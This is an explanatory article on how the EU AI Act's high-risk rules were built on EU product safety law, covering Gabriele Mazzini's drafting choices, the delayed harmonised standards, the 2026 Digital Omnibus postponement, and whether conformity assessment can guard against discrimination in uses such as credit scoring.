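# Gabriele Mazzini on building the EU AI Act on product safety law

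## How EU product safety law works, and Mazzini's part in the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others alone. Most of its provisions concern the systems in between, which it calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. A company may sell these systems only if they meet set requirements and pass a check beforehand. Gabriele Mazzini, then an official at the European Commission, the EU's executive, led the drafting of the 2021 proposal that became the Act. He and his colleagues modelled the high-risk rules on existing EU law for toys, machinery and medical devices.

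That body of law rests on the New Legislative Framework (NLF), a template the EU adopted in 2008 for laws that set safety requirements for products. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* lists thirty laws that now follow the template or are aligned with it, including the AI Act and laws on lifts, fireworks, pleasure boats, drones and batteries.

### From trade barriers to a common template

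The framework grew out of a trade problem. Suppose France and Germany each have a different rule for how thick a pressure vessel's wall must be. A manufacturer who wants to sell in both countries has to build two versions or give up one market, so the rules can keep out foreign goods as effectively as a customs duty. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a handbook on the whole field, officially describes how the EU dealt with this problem.

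At first the EU's predecessor tried to write a detailed technical text for each type of product. This "Old Approach" was slow because the texts were long and, until 1986, national governments had to agree on them unanimously. The texts were long mostly because authorities did not trust manufacturers to protect public health and safety. In a few fields, such as measuring instruments, authorities even issued the certificates themselves.

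Another method came out of a 1979 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in *Cassis de Dijon*, a dispute over a French liqueur that Germany would not admit. The court ruled that a product lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. A state may keep it out only to protect a legitimate public interest, and only as far as necessary. The Commission concluded that EU law needed to harmonise only essential requirements, since countries could block a product only for failing one of those. On 7 May 1985 the national governments approved a "New Approach" on that basis. Legislation would state the results that a product must achieve, and standards bodies would work out the technical detail. Some 27 directives followed, compared with roughly 700 traditional ones for industrial products, but a single New Approach directive could open the market for an entire industry.

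The Court had obliged countries to accept goods that their own authorities could not vouch for, but had given them no particular reason to trust those goods. So from 1989 the governments added a common menu of procedures for checking products before sale. The European Commission (2011) later reported that many non-compliant products still reached the market, that some of the independent bodies that checked products did poor work, and that the laws were inconsistent with one another.

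The EU fixed this with the 2008 package, which consists of two acts of 9 July that year. Regulation 765/2008 binds member states and companies directly. It set rules for market surveillance (checks by national authorities on products already on the market) and for accreditation (a national body's confirmation that the organisations that test and certify are competent). It also settled the meaning of the CE marking, the two letters found on products such as toys and kettles. Its preamble, which EU Monitor's *Requirements for accreditation and market surveillance relating to the marketing of products* (2008) reproduces, justifies a broad framework on the grounds that the EU can hardly legislate for every product that exists or may be developed.

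Decision 768/2008 is a set of model clauses covering definitions, the duties of makers and importers, and checking procedures. Parliament, Council and Commission committed themselves to using these clauses as systematically as possible in later product laws. The decision has no addressees, and a clause gains legal force only when such a law copies it or refers to it.

A third act, the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, replaced the enforcement provisions of Regulation 765/2008 in July 2021. It applies to 70 EU laws and gives authorities better tools for policing online sales and closer links to customs.

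### One toy, from the drawing board to the shop

A company that wants to sell a plush bear with button eyes must first analyse the risks. The eyes might come off and choke a child, the fur might burn, or the dye might be toxic. The company uses these risks to work out which EU laws apply and which of their essential requirements are relevant to the bear. Essential requirements are the broad results that a product must achieve by law, stated without technical detail. Most concern health and safety, although the European Commission notes that they may also protect property, the environment or scarce resources. One requirement for toys meant for very young children is that loose parts must be too large to swallow or inhale.

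The required size is set out in a harmonised standard, a technical standard that one of the three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes at the Commission's request. The toy standard describes a small test cylinder, and a part that fits inside it fails. Once the Commission has checked a standard and cited it in the EU's *Official Journal*, products built to it have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat them as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers.

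The presumption doesn't extend to hazards the standard leaves out, so if the bear has one, the company has to find it and deal with it. The company may also use another method instead of the standard, but then it has to show that the method meets the law's requirements. If a standard falls short, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation, but only the standards body can change the standard itself.

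One reason for splitting the work this way is that, under the Old Approach, every technical detail needed political agreement. Another is that techniques change. A law that states only the required results does not need regular amendment, because assessors judge each product by the technical knowledge available when it goes on sale, and manufacturers stay free to find better solutions. According to the Blue Guide, the method can be used only if legislators can distinguish essential requirements from technical specifications, the products are similar enough for common requirements to make sense, and the hazards lend themselves to standardisation. Plush bears easily meet these conditions, but it is much less obvious that AI does.

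The method also depends on standards being ready in time. A standard takes six years to write on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut that to four. If a standard is missing, manufacturers must still meet the essential requirements, but they have no ready-made way to show that they do.

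The next step is the conformity assessment, the check before sale. The template offers a range of procedures, called modules, and legislators choose from them for each type of product. In the lightest module, the manufacturer controls its own production without outside involvement. In the heaviest, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task, examines the design and approves the manufacturer's whole quality system. Under some laws, including toy law, the choice depends on standards. If harmonised standards cover all the bear's risks and the company has followed them, it may do the assessment itself. Otherwise, a notified body must examine a specimen.

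The company then puts its evidence into a technical file, which holds the risk analysis and an explanation of how the design deals with each risk. It also draws up a declaration of conformity, a short document that identifies the product and the manufacturer and states that the product meets all applicable EU requirements. A named person has to sign the declaration and give their position in the company, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)*. By issuing the declaration, the manufacturer takes legal responsibility for the bear. Finally, the company puts the CE marking on the bear.

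The CE marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets EU requirements. Shoppers often read it as a seal of official approval, but no public authority has looked at the bear at this point. The marking gives the bear access to the market, since no member state may then demand its own tests before the bear goes on sale. In a talk to diplomats in Geneva in April 2024, which appears in Diplo's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024), Mazzini likewise said that the mark signals that the maker followed EU law and that its advantage is free circulation.

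Liability law and market surveillance back up the manufacturer's assurance. Since 1985, producers have had to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the producers were not at fault. Under market surveillance, national authorities can ask for the technical file, test the bear, and order the company to correct it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from customers. They can also warn other countries through an EU alert system, and the Commission decides when member states disagree about a measure. Importers have their own duties, and a shop that sells the bear under its own brand takes on all the duties of a manufacturer.

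The manufacturer pays for nearly everything before the sale: the analysis, the tests, copies of the standards and the notified body's fee, if one is involved. Taxpayers mostly fund the surveillance authorities, although member states may let them recover the costs of a case from a company that broke the rules. Both arrangements could change. The October 2026 proposal would make standards written under EU law free to read. A month earlier, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026), the Commission was also preparing a law with a market surveillance fee and more centralised enforcement.

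Manufacturers mostly vouch for their own products, so the system depends on later checks, which are patchy. In a 2026 sweep, authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products. More than four in ten lacked required details, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). The sweep tested information duties under a separate law on general product safety, so it doesn't measure how many CE-marked goods are dangerous, but it suggests how much non-compliance authorities find when they check.

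The Commission published its own evaluation of the framework in 2022, more than a year after proposing to build the AI Act on it. The evaluation was mostly favourable, finding that the template had made product laws more consistent and more familiar to companies. The main weakness it found was that parts of the framework no longer fitted digital products and complex supply chains. The Commission has since announced a review of the rules on standards, the framework itself and market surveillance, under the joint name "European product act", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

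### Mazzini and the path of the Act

Mazzini is a lawyer who has spent much of his career in EU institutions. A conference biography from his time as an official, European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*, lists posts at the Court of Justice from 2001 to 2003 and in the European Parliament's legal service from 2004 to 2009. He then lived for eight years in the United States, where he worked for the Millennium Villages Project, a development programme in sub-Saharan Africa, and with start-ups in New York. In August 2017 he joined the Commission and worked on the law and policy of new technologies.

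His first large piece of work on AI regulation was the White Paper of February 2020, a consultation document he co-wrote. The proposal for the AI Act followed in April 2021. Samila (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, calls him its chief architect and lead author, and the conference biography says he "designed and co-drafted" it. These descriptions are compatible, because Mazzini led the team that wrote the proposal, though many people contributed and it went out in the Commission's name. He left the Commission in July 2024 and has since been a research affiliate and fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*. He was still an official when he gave the Geneva talk and when he spoke with Samila on 21 June and 1 July 2024, but he spoke to Spence as a private person.

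Only the Commission can propose an EU law, but it has no vote on the result. The Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, where the national governments sit, vote on the proposal much like the two chambers of a legislature. Each settles its own amendments, and their negotiators then meet with the Commission. The proposal becomes law only when the Parliament and the Council have approved an identical text.

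For the AI Act, this took three years, including one 36-hour negotiating session, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Act* (Sousa e Silva, 2024). The legislature finished adopting the Act in May 2024. It is dated 13 June 2024, appeared in the *Official Journal* on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August. Its duties were due to take effect in stages until mid-2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, has postponed those for high-risk systems. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, as they are for toys.

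Mazzini distinguishes his draft from the final Act. He told Spence that by the time he left, the final version had "evolved significantly from the initial vision". The Commission proposed four prohibited practices, and the Act as adopted had eight. One of the additions, a ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, came from Parliament. Parliament and Council also added the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The product-law design of the high-risk rules, including conformity assessment and CE marking, was already in the Commission's proposal.

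## Why he chose product law for high-risk AI, and what became of the standards

Product law normally starts from a type of object, such as a toy or a lift. AI is a set of techniques that can go into almost anything, so Mazzini's team first had to decide which software needed a check before sale. They did this in two ways, which he explained in the Geneva talk that Diplo transcribed.

### How the proposal turned software into a product

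One route to high-risk status relies on existing product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a toy, and the law on that product requires certification by an outside organization, called a notified body. For example, if a hospital pump uses AI to prevent overdoses and medical device law requires a notified body to certify the pump, the AI is high-risk. AI that only dims the pump's screen is not, because it doesn't affect safety. The team could therefore reuse the risk classes in medical device law and similar laws instead of ranking the dangers of these products again.

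The other route covers stand-alone software. The Act names eight areas, among them employment, education, migration and law enforcement, and lists specific uses under each. In employment, the list includes software that screens job candidates or evaluates workers' performance, but not software that plans the canteen menu. The Commission can add or remove uses within an area, but only the legislature can change the areas. Mazzini wanted the list to keep pace with technology. He told Samila that the Commission could not have broader power because the EU's constitutional order reserves the essential elements of a law for the legislature, although the executive usually works faster.

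Both kinds of system must meet the same requirements. Mazzini and Bagni (2023), in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector*, list data quality and governance, documentation and traceability, transparency, human oversight, robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. (Mazzini was an official when he co-wrote the article, which carries a note that it gives only the authors' views.) The provider of a CV screener, for example, must train it on suitable data, keep records that let an authority trace how it worked, tell employers how to read its scores and make sure a person can overrule it. Mazzini said in Geneva that his team had invented none of these requirements and had borrowed some from an expert group that advised the Commission. The requirements are essential requirements in the product-law sense. The Act does not set how accurate a CV screener has to be, just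 as toy law leaves the exact size of a loose part to a standard.

The provider then carries out the conformity assessment and affixes the CE marking. For nearly all the listed uses, it does this alone. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the only listed systems that can currently need a notified body are biometric ones, such as those that identify people by their faces. The maker of software that decides who gets a job interview can therefore assess it and put it on the market without a notified body, even if no standards exist. The maker of a plush bear can do the same only by following standards that cover all the risks.

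For AI inside a regulated product, the product's own law sets the procedure. Some of these laws, such as toy law, let a manufacturer skip the notified body by following harmonised standards. To do this for a product containing AI, the manufacturer must also have followed standards covering all the Act's requirements for AI, or common specifications, which the Commission can issue as a substitute. If a standard is missing, the manufacturer may have to pay a notified body for an assessment it could otherwise have avoided.

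Mazzini's team wanted to disturb national administrations as little as possible. Member states already had authorities that oversee notified bodies and police the markets for toys and machinery, so the proposal let them assign AI oversight to the same authorities. A country could gather its AI experts in one authority or spread them over several ministries, though spreading them would duplicate expertise. At EU level, the proposal added only a board where the national authorities would coordinate.

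Under the proposal, a bank that met certain banking rules would automatically satisfy some of the Act's duties, and financial supervisors would do the market surveillance. The European Central Bank objected that its role as a banking supervisor prevented it from acting as a market surveillance authority. Mazzini and Bagni recount that the Council then removed the ECB from that role and provided only that national authorities should send it relevant information.

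### His reasons

Mazzini started from the internal market. In Geneva he recalled that, when asked for a concept note on the law, he thought about the EU's market, values and stakeholders, and hardly at all about effects on businesses elsewhere. The legal basis was Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. If some countries responded to unsafe or discriminatory AI with their own rules, providers would face the same problem of differing national rules as the makers of pressure vessels. The Act therefore harmonises fully, so that, with some exceptions, a country cannot add its own requirements for an AI system. In-security.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that he also stressed consistent rules and legal certainty when he presented the proposal to the fire and security industry.

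This is a good argument for having one EU law, but Article 114 does not require that law to use CE markings and notified bodies. Mazzini also saw limits to what an internal market law should cover. His team left out military AI partly because they were uncomfortable setting rules for autonomous weapons in what he described as essentially consumer protection law.

Mazzini and Bagni give a more specific reason for choosing the NLF, which is that the EU had used it for many years, including for software-based products that already contained AI, such as medical devices. They refer readers to a longer treatment of the link between the framework and the Act that Mazzini published with Scalzo in the same year. This precedent is strong for AI inside regulated products, where manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities already knew the procedures, but weaker for the listed uses. A program that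 reads X-rays is a medical device, and its maker already answers to device law, but most makers of hiring or school admissions software had never dealt with a notified body or a CE marking.

Mazzini also wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He told his Geneva audience that this risk-based approach was the one idea they should take home. Product law suits the approach well because it already judges a product by its intended purpose, the use for which the maker designs and describes it. A model therefore has to be checked before it is used to screen job applicants, but not before it is used to help write birthday cards.

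Basing the Act on product law also limits its reach. A law student from Oxford pointed out that a company could build a high-risk system in the EU, sell it only abroad and escape the Act, whereas the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would still apply to personal data in a similar case. Mazzini agreed, apart from a possible exception for prohibited systems, and called the result paradoxical. He explained that the Act is about what companies place on the EU market.

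Mazzini also chose product law to avoid duplicating data protection law. The GDPR already governed much of what developers and users of AI do with personal data, and rules on how to design a product before sale could apply alongside it without changing it. In *EU AI Act*, a set of slides for a Swiss audience a year after he left the Commission, Mazzini (2025) still described the proposal's relationship with other EU law as "relatively clean", but he listed that relationship among the complications of the final Act.

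Some of the worst overlap is with product law itself. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews, singles out the Act's overlap with laws on medical devices, machinery and financial services. It reports that small companies in these areas often struggle to work out which rules apply and how to show that they comply with several at once.

His remaining reason was that AI changes faster than EU law. The proposal therefore kept the requirements abstract and left the technical detail to standards, which are easier to update. He told Samila that this would also let developers keep finding their own solutions. In Geneva he said that some of the vagueness people complained about was deliberate, but he regretted that too much of it came from the political process. He expected small companies in particular to comply mainly through standards.

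The 2025 slides describe the proposal as "99% product legislation", with "harmonized standards" in brackets, plus simple rules for prohibited and limited-risk uses. The 99% figure is not literal. In Geneva he had put the high-risk part at about nine-tenths of the final Act. The mention of standards matters because nearly everything in the high-risk design depends on them to turn broad aims into something an engineer can test.

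### The price, and the wait for standards

Mazzini said in Geneva that extending product law to software was new, and that his team chose to do it knowing there was "a price to pay" in implementation. This is slightly at odds with his 2023 argument that the framework already covered software with AI. The two statements are consistent if the new part was the listed uses, where software would count as a product even without a device or machine around it.

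Two precautions were meant to limit the downsides. The duties would start in stages because, Mazzini admitted, applying them all immediately would have caused trouble. The Commission also ordered the standards while the proposal was still under negotiation, although it normally waits until a law is final. He expected everything to be in place by the time the high-risk rules applied, then set for mid-2026.

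The Commission sent its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and gave them until August, but they missed the new deadline as well.

A senior official at the Dutch data protection authority had warned in December 2024 that much work remained on the standards, and told Euronews (2025) that standards create certainty for companies. By April 2025, the standards had been delayed to 2026. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that the Commission was then considering unspecified "alternative solutions" for companies.

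In October 2025 the two standards bodies took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and address any comments in the next version. They aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

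By then, CEN and CENELEC had published 15 of the 45 planned standards and the Commission had published none, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*. The Alliance, an association of small technology companies, was campaigning for a delay, but the distinction between the two kinds of publication matters because a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

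The first citation came a year later, for a standard called EN 18286. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its development work, records and responsibilities. The Act requires this of providers, but it is separate from the requirements that the AI system itself must meet. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates its importance in announcing that "This standard changes everything." In late October 2026, during the quarter that CEN and CENELEC had set as their target, the other requested standards, including those for the AI system itself, were still in development.

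Member states were late as well. In the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, sent before the high-risk duties were due to start, the signatories complained that only eight of the 27 member states had designated their market surveillance authorities. Mazzini's team had relied on existing offices to spare governments trouble, but each government still had to choose an office and find the experts.

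### The Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed uses were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that the standards and the national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

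The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other help for companies. The final text sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The delay also means that more systems will be exempt from the new requirements, because a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date may go on selling that model as long as its design does not change significantly. This rule is harder to apply to software that changes every few weeks than to a machine that leaves the factory in a fixed form, because someone has to decide which updates are significant.

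The Omnibus also clarifies that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, one of Mazzini's standard examples of a regulated product. Instead, the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other products, it has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, so that manufacturers need not meet a similar AI requirement twice. These changes weaken the idea of a single AI law for all sectors, but they keep the NLF, so an AI-driven machine will still need to meet essential requirements and carry a CE marking.

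In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later start does not reduce those demands.

### A slow process or the wrong template?

Mazzini grew more doubtful about the Act's effect on small companies. In mid-2024, while still an official, he told Samila that he was not sure it had struck the right balance for them. After leaving, he told Spence that startups and smaller makers of hiring software may struggle with the requirements, especially without harmonised standards, and that this could put them off building new AI products. This concern is consistent with his argument in Geneva. If standards are the main way for small companies to comply, those companies suffer most when standards are missing, since large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "appropriate"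 accuracy means.

*Making digital regulation work*, a March 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that complying through the finished standards will also cost a small or medium-sized company at least about €200,000 a year. The article calls for fewer standards and at least twelve more months. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that Mazzini was too hopeful in treating standards mainly as a help to small companies.

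The delay is arguably the result of a slow process and only weak evidence against the template. The Commission allowed less than two years for the whole set of standards, and even EN 18286, the first to be cited, took a little over three from request to adoption. Smith, who writes about AI standards, adds that the responsible committee is one of the largest and most diverse in memory, that it has to reach consensus, and that harmonised standards have been late before. On this view, Mazzini's mistake was the timetable, and the Commission could have avoided much of the trouble by setting realistic deadlines or starting the duties later.

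But one of Smith's explanations is that the Commission is asking for standards in areas where no state of the art exists. Toy standards could specify a test cylinder because people already knew what size of object can choke a small child. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether the person overseeing a CV screener is exercising judgement or just clicking "approve". The Blue Guide allows this kind of law only where the hazards lend themselves to standardisation, and more time does not guarantee that these hazards will.

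Mazzini raised a related doubt with Spence about whether one set of requirements could be specific enough for so many different applications. EN 18286 cannot settle this, because it is a quality management standard, and companies in many industries have long worked to such standards. The standards on data, accuracy and human oversight will be a harder test. The template will have worked, though late, if they contain checks that an engineer can run and an inspector can repeat. But if they mostly require each company to set its own targets and document them, providers will gain a presumption of conformity even though no one has decided how good a high-risk system must be.

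## Can product law protect fundamental rights?

It is rarely possible to test for discrimination the way an inspector tests a toy. To check whether a teddy bear's loose button eye is dangerous, the inspector drops it into a test cylinder. The dangerous size was set in advance, so the result is the same in Lisbon and Helsinki, whichever child owns the bear.

Under EU equality law, a bank discriminates directly if it refuses someone a loan because of their ethnic origin. It discriminates indirectly if a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the bank can show that it pursued a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A rule against lending in certain postcodes could be lawful in one city and unlawful in another, depending on who lives there, what the bank wanted to achieve and whether a less harmful rule would have worked. Courts usually weigh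 these factors after the event, on the facts of one case. A conformity assessment takes place before an AI system is sold and has to cover every bank that might buy it, though the provider may know little about how those banks will use it.

The Act nevertheless relies on product law to protect fundamental rights. It extends the EU's health and safety mechanisms to these rights and to a technology that many sectors use, as Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*.

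### Credit scoring

Mazzini and Bagni sort the AI that banks and insurers use by the interests it can harm. Some systems decide who gets a service, and can affect rights such as housing or health. Others personalise investment advice. Still others trade securities or run stress tests, where mostly money is at stake. Of all these, the Commission listed as high-risk only systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score. Parliament and Council later added systems used for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance.

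The proposal's preamble gives two reasons for listing credit scoring. A low score can prevent a person from getting housing, electricity or a phone contract, as well as a loan. A scoring system may also "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", for example based on ethnic origin, disability, age or sexual orientation. Machine learning improves the predictions because it can use more data and find more complicated patterns, but it makes the reasons for a refusal harder to see.

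Several of the high-risk requirements relate to discrimination. Legal scholar Marco Almada applies them to credit scoring in a chapter of *Digital Finance in the EU* (2025), edited by Moretti, Rinaldi and Schlosser. The provider's data must sufficiently represent the people the system will score and take account of local differences among them. A model trained on data about salaried workers in Munich, say, may misjudge seasonal workers in Puglia. The provider must also look for biases in the data, make the scores understandable to the bank's staff, let a person overrule them, and show that they are accurate enough to guide lending.

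A bank that builds its own scoring system is both provider and deployer. It tests the data, compiles the technical file, carries out its own assessment of the system, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. It does much of the remaining work through procedures it already has. Under the proposal, following banking rules would satisfy the duties on quality management and on monitoring the system in use. The bank would handle risk management, documentation and logs together with its existing paperwork.

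The proposal would also have made the conformity assessment part of the supervisor's regular review of the bank. The Council removed this because it considered the assessment the provider's responsibility. Supervisors now act after the assessment, and can demand the training data and even the source code, order corrections and impose fines. This spares banks a second bureaucracy, but it relies on officials whose main task is to keep banks sound. Almada notes that they will need legal expertise on rights outside their traditional remit.

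### What a standard would have to decide

In an invented example, a thousand people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 800 would repay it, but in group B only 600 would, perhaps because past discrimination has left its members with less steady incomes. The bank follows its model's recommendations.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
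| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 720 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 20 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Approved in total | 740 (74%) | 580 (58%) |
| Defaults among approved loans | 2.7% | 6.9% |

The model is fair by one measure, because an applicant who would repay has a 90% chance of approval in either group, but unfair by another, because the approval rate is 16 percentage points lower in group B. Better prediction would not remove the gap, since even a perfect model would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, a gap of 20 points. To raise group B to 740 approvals, the bank would have to lend to at least 140 people who would default, and to lower group A to 580, it would have to refuse at least 220 who would repay.

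A standard would have to specify which measure to use, how large a gap is tolerable, which groups to compare and how much money a lender must give up to narrow the gap. An engineer can calculate every figure in the table, but the figures do not determine who should bear the burden of past disadvantage. The measure that the model passes is also hard to check in practice, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

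*It's complicated* (2025), an article on fairness and the Act, says that the Act leaves the details of testing for discrimination to standardisation. It adds that if the Act requires tests only of the data that go into a system, a standard cannot necessarily require tests of its outputs. That would matter a great deal here, because the 16-point gap would remain even if the training data represented both groups perfectly.

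### The case against

Almada and Petit (2022), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the proposal as a medley of two kinds of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights. They say this combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. They find three familiar problems in the proposal: the law cannot keep pace with technology, its means do not match its ends, and institutions keep to the approaches they already know. In one version of the article, they warn that the Act may deliver too little of both safety and rights protection. In the later journal version, when the Act was already law, they warned again that the combination can fail.

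Other scholars object that these choices fall to CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose committees voters cannot remove. Veale, in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, examines five of the 2021 draft's articles on high-risk systems and identifies the value-laden choices they leave to standards bodies. The draft required providers to formulate "relevant assumptions" about their data. For a credit-scoring system, these include an assumption about what makes a person uncreditworthy. The draft also required any remaining risk to be "judged acceptable", without specifying whether this meant risk to individuals or to groups. A standards body that answers such questions makes policy, but Veale argues that one that leaves them to providers has hardly set a standard at all.

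*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) likewise argues that standards on fairness or transparency cannot avoid "hard normative questions". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) predicted that neither the Act nor the standards would answer them. The Commission told the standards committee to bring in expertise on fundamental rights. Experts can explain what is at stake in choosing between the measures in the table, but their expertise does not give them a mandate to make that choice.

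Self-assessment adds to the problem. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the 2021 draft already allowed it for every listed use except biometric identification. Mazzini and Bagni describe the listed systems as mainly raising concerns about fundamental rights. Outside checks under the Act therefore apply mostly to AI that could injure someone, while self-assessment applies mostly to AI that could discriminate.

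Human oversight is a weak substitute for an outside check. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) warns that the draft may have put unreasonable trust in people's ability to recognise bias, and criticises it for paying little attention to the causes of discrimination. In the invented example, a loan officer who sees one applicant at a time cannot notice the 16-point gap.

The 2021 draft also gave the rejected applicant no way to file a complaint, demand an explanation or claim compensation. It gave duties to companies and powers to authorities. Parents whose child chokes on a toy can seek compensation under liability law, but the preamble to the EU's 2024 directive on defective products states that discrimination alone does not trigger liability under the directive.

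### The replies

Mazzini and Bagni point out that EU law on fundamental rights, data protection, services and liability already applies to AI, and that the Commission designed the proposal with those rules in mind. On this view, the Act did not need to give the applicant a remedy. She can sue the bank under equality law, and a CE marking would not decide the case, because the presumption of conformity covers only the Act's own requirements. Data protection law also helps her, because in a 2023 ruling against Schufa, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR's limits on such decisions then apply.

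This reply works better for some applicants than for others. EU directives ban discrimination by ethnic origin and by sex in access to goods and services. The directives on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only employment, so someone refused credit because of her age has to rely on national law. When the Commission listed credit scoring, it named age, disability and sexual orientation among the grounds of discrimination.

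The better reply is that the Act applies before anyone suffers harm. A rejected applicant sees only her own refusal and may never suspect discrimination, because the pattern shows only across hundreds of cases. The Act requires the provider to look for bias before the system scores anyone and to keep records that others can examine later. Bodies that enforce equality law can ask for those records. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, they send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay, and they keep any other powers to get information directly from companies. Product law could therefore give courts evidence they now often lack, if companies measure and record the right things.

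Even so, the Act tolerates some harm. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) stresses that providers identify risks, apply controls and then accept the remaining risk, which it calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Without dismissing the Act, it argues for reading it as an administrative tool for coordinating 27 legal systems. Mantelero (2025) is more critical and considers it a weakness that the Act starts from risk without first setting out key principles for AI.

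### What Parliament and Council added

The fundamental rights impact assessment is one of three safeguards in the final Act that the 2021 draft lacked. Before using a listed system, certain deployers must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how staff will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring therefore has to do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer that screens CVs does not. The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve them.

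The 2026 amendment kept this duty but made it lighter. The bank may now refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of repeating the analysis. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for deployers, prepared with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and confirms that the duty starts on 2 December 2027.

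Another addition is the right to complain. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can write to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work but does not have to rule on the complainant's own case.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that deployers base on listed high-risk systems. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

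The preamble to the Digital Omnibus mentions no change to either right. It says the postponement covers the sections on classification, requirements and companies' duties, and both rights are in another part of the Act. But the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. An applicant probably cannot rely on that right before then.

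The Omnibus also made it easier to look for discrimination. A bank cannot tell whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use this data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to deployers and to other AI systems, under strict safeguards and only if no other data will do. It does not make these checks mandatory.

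From December 2027, a rejected applicant should be able to find out how the score counted against her, alert the authority, and bring an equality claim with better evidence than before. The Act itself does not entitle her to compensation or to a new decision on the loan.

### Mazzini's own position

While at the Commission, Mazzini told Samila of IESE Business School that AI products should meet minimum safety standards and not lead to undesired effects such as illegal discrimination. He thought one set of common rules should cover both. After leaving the Commission, he still supported treating hiring software as high-risk, and cited a scandal over biased recruitment software at Amazon.

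Mazzini's doubt about whether common requirements are specific enough led him towards a different design. He told Spence that a more adaptive, sector-specific approach could have helped, though it would have needed strong coordination between regulators. In the second part of the interview, he said he would now advise starting "sector by sector", with a few clearly defined high-risk uses, and building up supervision step by step.

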